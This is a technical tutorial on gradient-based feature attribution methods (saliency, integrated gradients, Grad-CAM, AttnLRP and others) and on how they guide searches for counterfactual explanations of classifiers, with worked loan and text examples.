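# Using gradient-based feature attribution to find counterfactuals and explain a classifier's decisions

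## What attributions and counterfactuals say about a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" or film reviews into "positive" and "negative". Engineers build most modern classifiers by training, which means adjusting the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so anyone who wants to know why an application was refused has to work out the reason afterwards. Two of the most common tools for this in the field of explainable AI are attributions and counterfactuals. An attribution is a score for each feature of an input, meant to measure how much that feature matters to one output. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, close to the original, that the classifier puts in another class. Researchers often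 combine the two by computing attributions from the classifier's gradient and using the scores to decide which parts of the input to change.

The explained classifier is the trained model whose decisions we want to explain. Its input is a set of features, such as the income on a loan form, the words of a review or the pixels of a photograph. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become probabilities of about 88% and 12%.

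An input is on the decision boundary when two classes tie for the highest score. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues mapped some small boundaries completely in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). In one experiment, they asked language models whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, for all 1,920 combinations of age and education. The answers form a two-dimensional grid, and the boundary lies between neighboring "yes" and "no" answers.

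The gradient of a logit contains one derivative per feature. Each derivative measures how fast the logit rises or falls when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

### A loan and a film review

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave what is probably the best-known example of a counterfactual explanation. A bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. To see how an attribution differs, give the bank an invented rule:

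logit for approval = 0.2 × income in thousands of pounds + 0.5 × years at current address − 10

Fix the logit for refusal at zero, so that the bank approves whenever the result is zero or more. An applicant with £30,000 and two years at the address gets 6 + 1 − 10 = −3, a refusal. The gradient is 0.2 per thousand pounds and 0.5 per year. Gradient saliency, the simplest gradient-based attribution, uses the sizes of these slopes as scores, and here it ranks the address above the income. (The order would reverse if the form recorded income in tens of thousands, because the slope would then be 2. Raw slopes depend on units.)

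A counterfactual, unlike an attribution, describes a change to the input that would reverse the decision. Raising the income to £45,000 brings the logit to zero, and the bank approves. Six more years at the address would do the same, and so would £10,000 more income and two more years. Wachter and colleagues expected a decision to have several counterfactuals. They wanted counterfactuals to change the input as little as possible, but warned that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, since some facts about a person are easier to change than others.

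*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) uses the example "I loved the movie", which a classifier labels positive. Changing "loved" to "hated" makes the label negative. An attribution might well give "loved" the highest score, but the score doesn't indicate what to replace the word with. Changing it to "adored" would presumably leave the label positive. Some of the failed attempts in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) had this problem. A language model altered every important word, but the classifier's prediction stayed the same because the language model had deleted the words or replaced them with synonyms.

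### Two different questions

An attribution of this kind shows which features the logit responds to around one input, but it doesn't show a change that alters the class, as a counterfactual does. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a small example. It has three yes/no features, A, B and C, with weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and a classifier that outputs class 1 when the weighted sum reaches 0.5.

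With all three features on, the sum is 0.6. Switching A off leaves 0.2 and changes the class. Switching B off leaves 0.5, and the class doesn't change unless C is switched off too. If C is already off, the sum starts at 0.5, and switching off B alone changes the class. B's slope is 0.1 in both cases, so its attribution is the same even though the counterfactuals differ.

The example also shows the difference between necessary and sufficient features. A feature is necessary for a prediction if changing it alone changes the class, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the class however the other features change. With all three features on, A is necessary, but it is not sufficient because A without B and C reaches only 0.4.

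Attributions and counterfactuals can differ widely on real data. Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods that can work without a classifier's gradient by feeding it altered inputs. On three income and credit datasets, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On hospital records with over 200 features, where the model predicted whether a patient would be admitted, LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint first, SHAP ranked demographic features first, and scores derived from counterfactuals favoured the triage features. These results may not hold for gradient-based attribution, although the A, B, C example applies to gradients directly.

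A similar mismatch appears when language models explain their own decisions. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that judge whether two records describe the same thing. The features that ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 changed in their counterfactuals overlapped little with those they had scored as important. Claude-4.6 was more consistent.

A counterfactual also depends on its contrast class, the class the edit is meant to produce. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, illustrate this with the question of where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is "the drawer". It isn't "on the bed" because the pillow case is not in use, and deleting "not" would change the answer. It isn't "in the laundry hamper" because the pillow case is clean, and the edit for that contrast is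 to replace "clean" with "dirty". Ross and colleagues object that ordinary highlights don't specify the contrast class. An analyst can partly address this by differentiating the contrast class's logit, but the result still only marks places in the text, without supplying the replacement words.

Counterfactuals are not the better tool in every case, because some are correct but useless. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia et al., 2021) gives the example of a smile classifier. Adding a smile to a face flips the prediction but teaches the developer nothing, whereas a flip caused by adding sunglasses reveals a fault. Counterfactuals also describe only the classifier. The bank's model would approve the applicant at £45,000, but this doesn't show whether the applicant would then repay the loan.

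### Why let the gradient guide the search

One could find the best counterfactual by trying every change. Mayne and colleagues could do this because they limited their datasets to between two and four features and fewer than 2,000 combinations each. But the number of combinations grows exponentially, with *m* yes/no features giving 2^*m*. The film reviews that Ross and colleagues edited have about 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are 2^230, or about 10^69, ways to choose which tokens to change, and each chosen token also needs a replacement.

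Computing the gradient takes less computation than testing features one at a time, which requires a separate run of the classifier for each feature. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, and back-propagation works through the chain from output to input, multiplying the slopes of the individual steps. One backward pass gives the derivative of a logit with respect to every feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) stressed this speed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they ranked the pixels of photographs. They interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs little change to move the class score a lot, an interpretation that suits a counterfactual search well.

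A gradient is only reliable near the input where it was computed. Simonyan and colleagues justified their scores by treating the network as approximately linear in the neighbourhood of the image, but a counterfactual lies across a decision boundary that may be some distance away. Over that distance, logits can change nonlinearly and features can interact, as B and C did above. The ranking is therefore a guess about which features to change, and the search still has to run the classifier on each candidate it finds.

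### The procedure

Published methods differ in detail and sometimes fold several steps into one loop, but the work generally goes in this order:

1. Compute an attribution score for every feature of the input.
2. Choose a mask, meaning the set of features that the search may change. Usually these are the ones with the highest scores. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, take the top 25% of words.
3. Edit the masked places. The editor, which is the model or procedure that writes the new content, may be a numerical optimiser for a table, a language model for text or an image generator for photographs.
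4. Check the flip by running the explained classifier on the edited input.
5. Shrink the edit. Ross and colleagues run a binary search over mask sizes between 0% and 55% of the text, looking for a small mask that still reaches the contrast class.
6. Test the scores for faithfulness (do they match what the classifier actually responds to?) and for stability (do they stay the same under changes that should not matter?).
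7. Report the result, with the failed attempts in the count.

Even with guidance this takes time. Ross and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per film review.

Step 6 is still necessary after a successful flip at step 4. Nguyen and colleagues found that their language models based edits on their own knowledge of what, for example, a positive review looks like. Such edits flip an accurate classifier because its labels are mostly correct, so they may reveal little about the features this particular classifier uses.

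### Flip rate, edit size and plausibility

Flip rate, which many papers call validity, is the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the explained classifier's prediction. Papers apply this definition differently. Ross and colleagues count an edit only if it reaches the chosen contrast class, while Nguyen and colleagues count any change of class, which is an easier test when there are three or more classes. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) takes its attributions from BERT, a small language model trained as the classifier, but measures flips on the large language model that also writes the edits. A high flip rate there does not establish that the edits changed BERT's prediction. Comparing flip rates across papers therefore requires checking which model's predictions each paper measured.

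Edit size is how much of the input changed. For text, the usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, often divided by the length of the original. Turning "I loved the movie" into "I hated the movie" takes one substitution in four words, or 0.25. The result can exceed 1 if the editor adds a lot of text; one of the editors that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 2.10 on news articles. For tabular data, researchers can count the changed features or measure how far their values moved, and the two measures can rank edits differently. The applicant who needs £15,000 more changes one feature by a lot, while the applicant who needs £10,000 and two years more changes two features by less.

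Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles real data of its kind. *NICE* (2021), which presents a counterfactual method for tabular data, treats plausibility as a concept that cannot be measured directly. Researchers therefore use proxies. Ross and colleagues compare how well a language model predicts the edited text and the original. A ratio of 1.0 means that the edit reads about as naturally as the original.

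These goals conflict. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package of the same name, notes that an input very close to the original tends to get a similar prediction. Small edits therefore often fail to flip the prediction. Mayne and colleagues measured this by asking language models for counterfactuals to the models' own predictions, with no gradient to guide them. On the income task, 97% of the edits flipped the prediction on average, but the figure fell to 36% when the instructions demanded the smallest possible edit. Without that instruction, OpenAI's o3 flipped every case in the heart-disease data, but overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of half the span of the dataset. Measuring only the flip rate or only the size of the edits would have made these counterfactuals look better than they were.

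McAleese and Keane found a related difference between methods. Methods that choose word substitutions using the classifier's gradient flipped predictions more reliably, while methods that use a language model to write the counterfactuals produced more natural text.

### A short history

Simonyan and colleagues applied gradient saliency to image networks in 2013 and credited a similar technique to a 2010 paper. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which a company could give people without exposing the inner workings of its model. HotFlip (2018) used derivatives to choose substitutions in text, but its purpose was to fool classifiers. In 2020, Ross and colleagues combined gradients and counterfactuals to explain classifiers, using gradients to choose the words and a specially trained editor to rewrite them. Language models later made the special training unnecessary,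 and *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes using off-the-shelf models as editors. In one variant, the editor also identifies the important words, which is risky. When Wang and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on news articles, the list included words absent from the article in 64.5% of cases. Their own method and that of Nguyen and colleagues, both from 2025, kept the prompted editor but used the classifier to score the words. Both approaches are still in use. In one condition of *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a language model picks out words in its own input and then edits only a minimal set of them, while *MaskDiME* (2026) uses a classifier's gradients to decide which regions of a photograph an image generator may alter.

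## Computing the attribution score

The first step in gradient-based attribution is to choose which output to differentiate: one class's logit, its probability, the training loss, or the difference between two logits. The choice can change how the features rank.

### Which output to differentiate

Early work mostly used the logit of the predicted class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that this logit can have almost any gradient without affecting the classifier's decisions. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. If we add the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit, a factor of e^g appears in both halves of the fraction and cancels:

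e^(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + g) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The probabilities stay the same, but each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g.

Attributions computed from a single logit can be misleading, as the invented bank rule shows. Its approval logit was 0.2 × income + 0.5 × years − 10, and its refusal logit was zero. Subtracting 0.2 × income from both makes the approval logit 0.5 × years − 10 and the refusal logit −0.2 × income, but doesn't change the bank's decisions. Income now has a slope of zero in the approval logit, so an analyst who differentiated only that logit would conclude that income doesn't matter. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes the same manipulation on VGG19, an image classifier. The manipulation strongly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits and left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

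This is unlikely to happen to a classifier by accident, but an ordinary network's logits may still share a component of unknown size, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't determine g. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that a logit's gradient reflects what typical members of the class look like more than what distinguishes them from other classes. In their experiments on small photographs, a training penalty that brought the logits closer to the distribution of real images made the gradients better at picking out unimportant pixels, and the opposite penalty made them worse. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

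Subtracting one logit from another removes g:

m(x) = z_predicted(x) − z_contrast(x)

A counterfactual also has to push this margin, m, below zero, so that the contrast class overtakes the predicted class. The search still has to check that a third class hasn't overtaken both. Recent work on language models often uses a similar difference between logits. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, take the difference between the logits of singular and plural verb forms. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, subtract the logit of a correct next word from that of the wrong word a model chose.

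The shift doesn't change probabilities either, but they have other drawbacks. With two classes, the gradient of the predicted probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of m. The ranking is therefore the same, but at p = 0.9999 the gradient is about 10,000 times smaller and can be lost in numerical noise. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar warning about the loss. With more classes, both the probability and the loss compare the predicted class with a weighted mixture of all the others, in which an unlikely contrast class has little weight.

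Using the margin doesn't make gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a tiny, rapid ripple, ε·sin(kx), to the loss, and adding it to a margin has the same effect. With ε = 0.001 and k = 10,000, the ripple changes the output by at most 0.001 but changes the slope by up to 10.

Below, f stands for whichever output the analyst differentiates, preferably m.

### Contribution and leverage

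Gradient saliency uses the size of the slope, and gradient × input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

saliencyᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both methods need one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Saliency takes the absolute value of the gradient, which discards its sign. A counterfactual search should keep the sign because it shows whether to raise or lower the feature.

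Gradient × input estimates how far f would fall if the feature's value became zero. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) gives a more general form, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which estimates how far f would fall if the feature took its value from another input, x′. Gradient × input is the case where x′ is zero.

Consider a classifier with the score 3·x₁ + x₂ − 6, which labels an input positive when the score is above zero. At the input (1, 5) the score is 3 + 5 − 6 = 2. Gradient × input ranks x₂ first, with 5 against 3, because x₂ contributed more to the total. But x₁ has the steeper slope. Lowering x₁ by 0.67 brings the score to the boundary, whereas x₂ has to fall by 2. If the aim is the smallest edit to a single feature, the slope gives the better ranking. In general, the change that feature *i* needs is

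f(x) / |∂f/∂xᵢ|

which is exact for a linear score and only an estimate for a neural network.

Gradient × input is still useful to the search, because a feature may have a large gradient but be unable to move far enough to flip the class. If neither feature can go below zero, lowering x₁ can reduce the score by at most 3, and lowering x₂ by at most 5. The score has to fall by 2, so either feature is enough. If the score had been 4, only x₂ could have flipped the class alone, despite its smaller gradient.

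As with the loan form, the ranking by slope depends on the units. If x₁ is a length in metres, switching to centimetres changes its value to 100 and its slope to 0.03, so x₂ ranks first. The "smallest" edit also changes, because x₁ now has to fall by 67 rather than 0.67. A common remedy is to measure each feature in multiples of its standard deviation in the training data. If the standard deviation is 0.1 metres for x₁ and 2 for x₂, the boundary is 6.7 standard deviations away along x₁ and only one away along x₂, so x₂ is the easier feature to change by this measure.

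Gradient × input doesn't depend on a feature's scale. If a value of 1 with a gradient of 3 is rescaled to 100, the gradient becomes 0.03 and the product is still 3. However, the score does depend on where the feature's zero is. Recording a temperature in kelvin instead of Celsius adds 273 to the value without changing the gradient, which can make the score much larger. Subtracting a reference temperature, as in the version with x′, removes this dependence.

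### Saturation and integrated gradients

The following classifier shows how badly the slope at the input can mislead a search that has to move further away:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.2·x₂

ReLU returns its argument if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The classifier predicts the positive class if f is at least 0.8. Neither feature can be negative. At the input (2, 1), f is 1.2.

Increasing x₁ raises f until x₁ reaches 1 and then has no effect, which is called saturation. At x₁ = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both (0, 0.2). Both rank x₂ first, but lowering x₂ to zero leaves f at 1.0 and the class positive, while lowering x₁ below 0.6 changes the class.

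Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With (0, 0) as the baseline, x₁ rises from 0 to 2 along the line to the input. The output's slope with respect to x₁ is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x₁ a score of 1. The slope with respect to x₂ is 0.2 throughout, and x₂ rises by 1, so its score is 0.2. The attribution is therefore (1, 0.2), which ranks x₁ first.

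The two scores add up to 1.2, the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness, which can be used to check the arithmetic. Software approximates the integral with a sum over *k* points on the line, which takes *k* forward and backward passes. With five equally spaced points ending at the input, the slopes of f along x₁ are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so x₁'s score is 0.8. The two scores then total 1.0 instead of 1.2, so five points are too few.

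Completeness guarantees what the scores add up to, but it doesn't guarantee that their ranking predicts the effect of an edit. Arora and colleagues discuss a proof that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at that effect. Integrated gradients also doesn't remove the difference between contribution and leverage. On 3·x₁ + x₂ − 6 with a baseline of zero, the slopes never change, so the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 5, the same as gradient × input. An analyst who wants the smallest edit still has to work out how far each high-scoring feature must move.

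SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over *n* copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad takes *n* forward and *n* backward passes. It is meant to even out slopes that vary erratically from one point to the next, and it can detect a slope beyond a flat region only if the noise is large enough. In the saturated example, x₁ has a slope of 1 whenever the noise takes it below 1. With σ = 1 this happens about 16% of the time, so x₁ averages 0.16, still less than x₂'s 0.2. With σ = 2 it happens 31% of the time, and x₁ scores higher than x₂. (These figures allow the noisy copies to go below zero, which real inputs could not.) Arras and colleagues left both SmoothGrad and integrated gradients out of their comparison, partly because the methods need settings such as the noise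 or the baseline, and there is no criterion for tuning these without a known right answer.

### Choosing the baseline

In the saturated example, the baseline (0, 0) worked because the classifier puts it in the other class. The baseline (1.5, 0) is still classified as positive, and the classifier's output has zero slope in x₁ everywhere on the line from there to the input. Integrated gradients therefore returns (0, 0.2), the same misleading answer as before. The baseline for a counterfactual search should normally be an input that the classifier assigns to the contrast class.

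The choice of baseline can determine which feature ranks highest. The refused applicant has an income of £30,000, two years at their address and an approval margin of −3. If the baseline is an approved applicant with £45,000 and two years, integrated gradients assigns the whole −3 to income. If the baseline is an approved applicant with £30,000 and eight years, it assigns the whole −3 to time at the address. Each attribution is correct relative to its baseline, so a score reported without its baseline is an incomplete explanation.

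For images, software often uses a black picture as the baseline. The formula multiplies by the difference between a feature and its baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline scores zero whatever the slopes are. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, show this in a photograph of a Doberman, where the black parts of the dog receive no credit while some goes to the white background. They list alternatives others have tried, including white, blurred and noisy images and samples from the training data, and find no consensus on which is best. Almost none of these baselines depend on the classifier under study.

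Their own method, IG², constructs a counterfactual and uses it as the baseline. It works like this:

1. Pick a reference input from another class.
2. Starting from the original input, take small gradient steps that bring the network's internal activations (usually those in the layer before the logits) closer to the activations for the reference.
3. Use the end point as the baseline and the steps as the path, instead of a straight line.
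4. Add up the gradients of the output along this path, each multiplied by the step taken there.

Written out, with γⱼ for the *j*-th point on the path, h for the activations and r for the reference, the score is

IG²ᵢ = Σⱼ ∂f(γⱼ)/∂xᵢ · ∂‖h(γⱼ) − h(r)‖²/∂xᵢ · η/Wⱼ

where η sets the step size and Wⱼ normalises each step. A feature scores highly when the output responds to it and changing it also moves the input towards the other class. Every step needs two gradients, so IG² costs roughly twice as much as integrated gradients with the same number of steps. Zhuo and Ge report better attributions than earlier methods on photographs, handwritten digits, faces, questions and maps of defects on silicon wafers.

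The method is slightly circular for finding a counterfactual, because the baseline is already a candidate. Zhuo and Ge also propose the difference between the input and this baseline as an attribution in its own right. However, the candidate may change every pixel a little, and nothing in the objective keeps it realistic, so the scores could still help to choose a smaller mask for a separate editor.

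The path can also fail to move along a feature whose gradient is zero. In the saturated example, take the activations to be ReLU(1 − x₁) and x₂, and the reference to be (0, 0). At x₁ = 2 the ReLU is flat, so the steps change only x₂, and x₁ gets a score of zero. A straight-line path to the same reference would give x₁ a nonzero score. Such exact flatness is presumably rarer in a large network, where each pixel feeds many units.

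### Grad-CAM for image regions

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through a series of feature maps, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the last set of maps and average it over all *Z* positions, which gives one weight per map:

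αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂z_c/∂Aₖ(position)

They then add up the maps with these weights and discard negative values:

heatmap(position) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(position))

For example, a photograph shows a cat and a dog. Map 1 responds to stripes and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", and map 2 responds to snouts and has a weight of −0.3. The activations are (4, 0) where the cat is, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the heatmap shows 2. They are (0, 5) where the dog is, so the sum is −0.3 × 5 = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

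To find counterfactual regions, Selvaraju and colleagues negate the gradient. The weights become −0.5 and 0.3, the cat disappears from the heatmap, and the dog appears with a value of 1.5. The negated map shows the regions that count against the class, which the ordinary map discards. Removing the dog should make the network more confident about "cat". To reach a contrast class, a search can therefore compute that class's negated map and edit the regions where it is high. But the map still comes from a single logit, so g can distort it. Applying the ordinary formula to the margin avoids this and highlights the regions that favour the predicted class over the contrast class.

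Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, because the calculation stops at the last feature maps. Its heatmap is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells on VGG, so a mask based on it can locate the dog but not the particular features to alter. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, which covers patches of the image one at a time and measures how the score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient.

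### From embeddings to one number per word

Text requires an extra step to get one score per token. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient has one component for each number. Arras and colleagues describe two ways to combine these components. One is to take a norm, such as the sum of their absolute values or the sum of their squares. The other is to take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is gradient × input summed over the embedding. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, we can add the pieces' scores to get a score for the word.

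The dot product of a word's embedding and gradient can be zero even when the L1 norm of the gradient is not. For example, an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, but the absolute values of the gradient sum to 0.9. The sign of the dot product can show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. However, the dot product estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros, which don't represent any word. The norm has no sign and only measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the embedding, including changes that no real word would produce.

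Neither of them estimates the effect of a particular substitution. Gradient × input with a reference is more suitable for that, because it multiplies the gradient by the new word's embedding minus the old one's. If the new embedding is (−1, −1), the difference is (−3, 0) and the margin should fall by about 0.9, even though the old word's dot product was zero. An analyst who masks only the words with high dot products would have missed this substitution.

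### Transformers

Plain gradients often work badly on transformers, which include nearly all current language models and many image classifiers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traces this mainly to the attention heads, which mix information between tokens, and to layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size.

Normalisation is a particular problem for gradient × input. Doubling all of a normalisation layer's inputs leaves its output almost unchanged. The sum of gradient × input over all the inputs measures how the output changes when they all grow in proportion, so it is near zero however important the inputs are. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *AttnLRP* that about 99% of the relevance is lost with typical settings.

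AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP methods start with the value of the output and pass it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides the share it receives, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. A neuron that computed 6 + 4 = 10 and receives a relevance of 5 passes back 3 and 2. For normalisation, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, so the relevance passes through intact. For attention, where the network multiplies attention weights by the tokens' values, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. It then passes the weights' half back through their softmax using gradient × input. An older version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values.

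AttnLRP is closely related to the methods above, though its vocabulary is different. Arras and colleagues proved that it equals gradient × input with a few rules changed in the backward pass, and their implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. AttnLRP still needs one forward and one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same formulation to forecasting models.

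Arras and colleagues compared the scores on sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. A good attribution should rank the verb's subject highly. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Score | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
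| CP-LRP | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

The gradient norm matches AttnLRP on BERT, a common choice for text classifiers, but is barely better than random on Llama. Gradient × input does badly everywhere. The test assumes that a model uses the subject when it picks the right verb, which is plausible but not certain.

Achtibat and colleagues instead removed tokens in order of their scores and measured how much the output changed. Random scores got about zero on this test. On film reviews classified by Llama 2, gradient × input got 0.12, SmoothGrad 0.25, integrated gradients 1.23, CP-LRP 1.72 and AttnLRP 2.50. On photographs, AttnLRP got 6.19 and CP-LRP 2.53, but most of that gap came from a noise-reducing rule for the linear layers, since CP-LRP got 6.06 with the same rule.

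These two papers share some researchers, so the results of Tan and colleagues are a useful outside check. Their test is also closer to a counterfactual search. They took 60 cases in which a language model had chosen a wrong word, and masked input tokens in order of their scores until the model no longer chose that word. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. In one case, the prompt forbade commas and the model wrote one anyway. The gradient scores were highest for words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP methods gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues didn't compare these results with masking tokens at random, so it isn't clear how good 3.7 is.

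AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a program multiplies its inputs, a flaw that plain gradients lack. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the product x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which is 24. If the program multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, splitting the relevance in half at each multiplication gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. Gradient × input gives each input a score of 24 in either order.

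You et al. also found that CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of removing each token on its own from texts classified by BERT. Achtibat et al. had found the reverse when removing many tokens in sequence, though on different models. CP-LRP might therefore work better for a search that changes a single word, and AttnLRP for one that changes several, but neither group tested this.

Newer methods mostly extend these rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also computes attributions for the tokens' positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that standard software records for back-propagation, aiming to make it work on any architecture. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a 2026 method for image transformers that, like CP-LRP, keeps the attention weights fixed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled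 Retained Information* (2026) describes Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention maps for models that generate text one token at a time.

### Which score for which question

The costs below are in pairs of one forward and one backward pass, and "margin" is the predicted class's logit minus the contrast class's.

| Question | Score | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature needs the smallest change to flip the class? | Gradient of the margin, with features scaled by their spread | 1 | Misses saturated features |
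| Which features contribute most, compared with zero? | Gradient × input | 1 | Saturation; zero may mean nothing; weak on transformers |
| Which features explain the difference from a chosen input of the contrast class? | Integrated gradients with that input as the baseline | One per step | The ranking depends on the baseline |
| Which features would move this input towards the contrast class, according to the network's own activations? | IG² | About two per step | The path can stall; the baseline may be unrealistic |
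| Which features matter on average near this input? | SmoothGrad | One per noisy copy | The ranking depends on the noise level |
| Which image regions favour the predicted class over the contrast class? | Grad-CAM on the margin | Less than 1 | Coarse regions |
| Which image regions count against the contrast class? | Grad-CAM with the contrast logit's gradient negated | Less than 1 | Coarse regions; a shared shift in the logits |
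| Which words should a search change in a transformer's input? | AttnLRP or CP-LRP on the margin | 1 | AttnLRP depends on how the program orders its multiplications |

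## Turning scores into a counterfactual search

Many counterfactual searches start from an objective that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. It adds a prediction loss, which is small when the classifier's output is close to the desired one, to a penalty for moving away from the original input. Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, write it as

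L(x′) = λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, x′ is the candidate and y′ is the desired output. The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature *j*, which is how far a typical training value lies from the median. The number λ sets how much the prediction counts relative to the distance. The search minimises L, and if the output isn't close enough to y′, it raises λ and minimises again.

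### What the gradient does on its own

A search that minimises L by gradient descent already uses the classifier's gradient. At the original input, the prediction loss pulls on feature *j* with a strength of 2λ · |f(x) − y′| · |∂f/∂xⱼ|, and the penalty resists with a strength of 1/MADⱼ. The feature moves only if the pull is stronger:

MADⱼ · |∂f/∂xⱼ| > 1 / (2λ · |f(x) − y′|)

The left side is gradient saliency with the feature measured in median absolute deviations, and the right side is the same for every feature. The objective therefore has a built-in feature mask, even if nobody computes an attribution.

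The refused loan applicant has an income of £30,000, two years at the address and an approval margin of −3. If the median absolute deviations are £10,000 and three years, the scaled slopes are 2 for income and 1.5 for time at the address. Income starts to change once λ exceeds 1/12. Time at the address never changes, because the rising income shrinks the remaining gap too quickly. With λ = 10 and y′ = 0, the search stops at £44,875, which is £125 short of approval. A search that aims exactly at the boundary always stops slightly short, so y′ should lie a little beyond the boundary.

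The choice of distance affects how many features change. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give formulas for the shortest route to the boundary of a linear score under three distances. For this applicant they give:

| What the search minimises | Extra income | Extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scaled changes | £15,000 | 0 |
| Sum of their squares | £9,600 | 2.2 |
| The largest scaled change | £8,600 | 2.6 |

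Squared distances are risky for tables with many columns. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues explain in *FIMAP* that, for a linear classifier, the smallest change under a squared penalty is in the direction of its weight vector, so every feature with a nonzero weight changes. A counterfactual for a table with 200 features can therefore involve 200 tiny changes.

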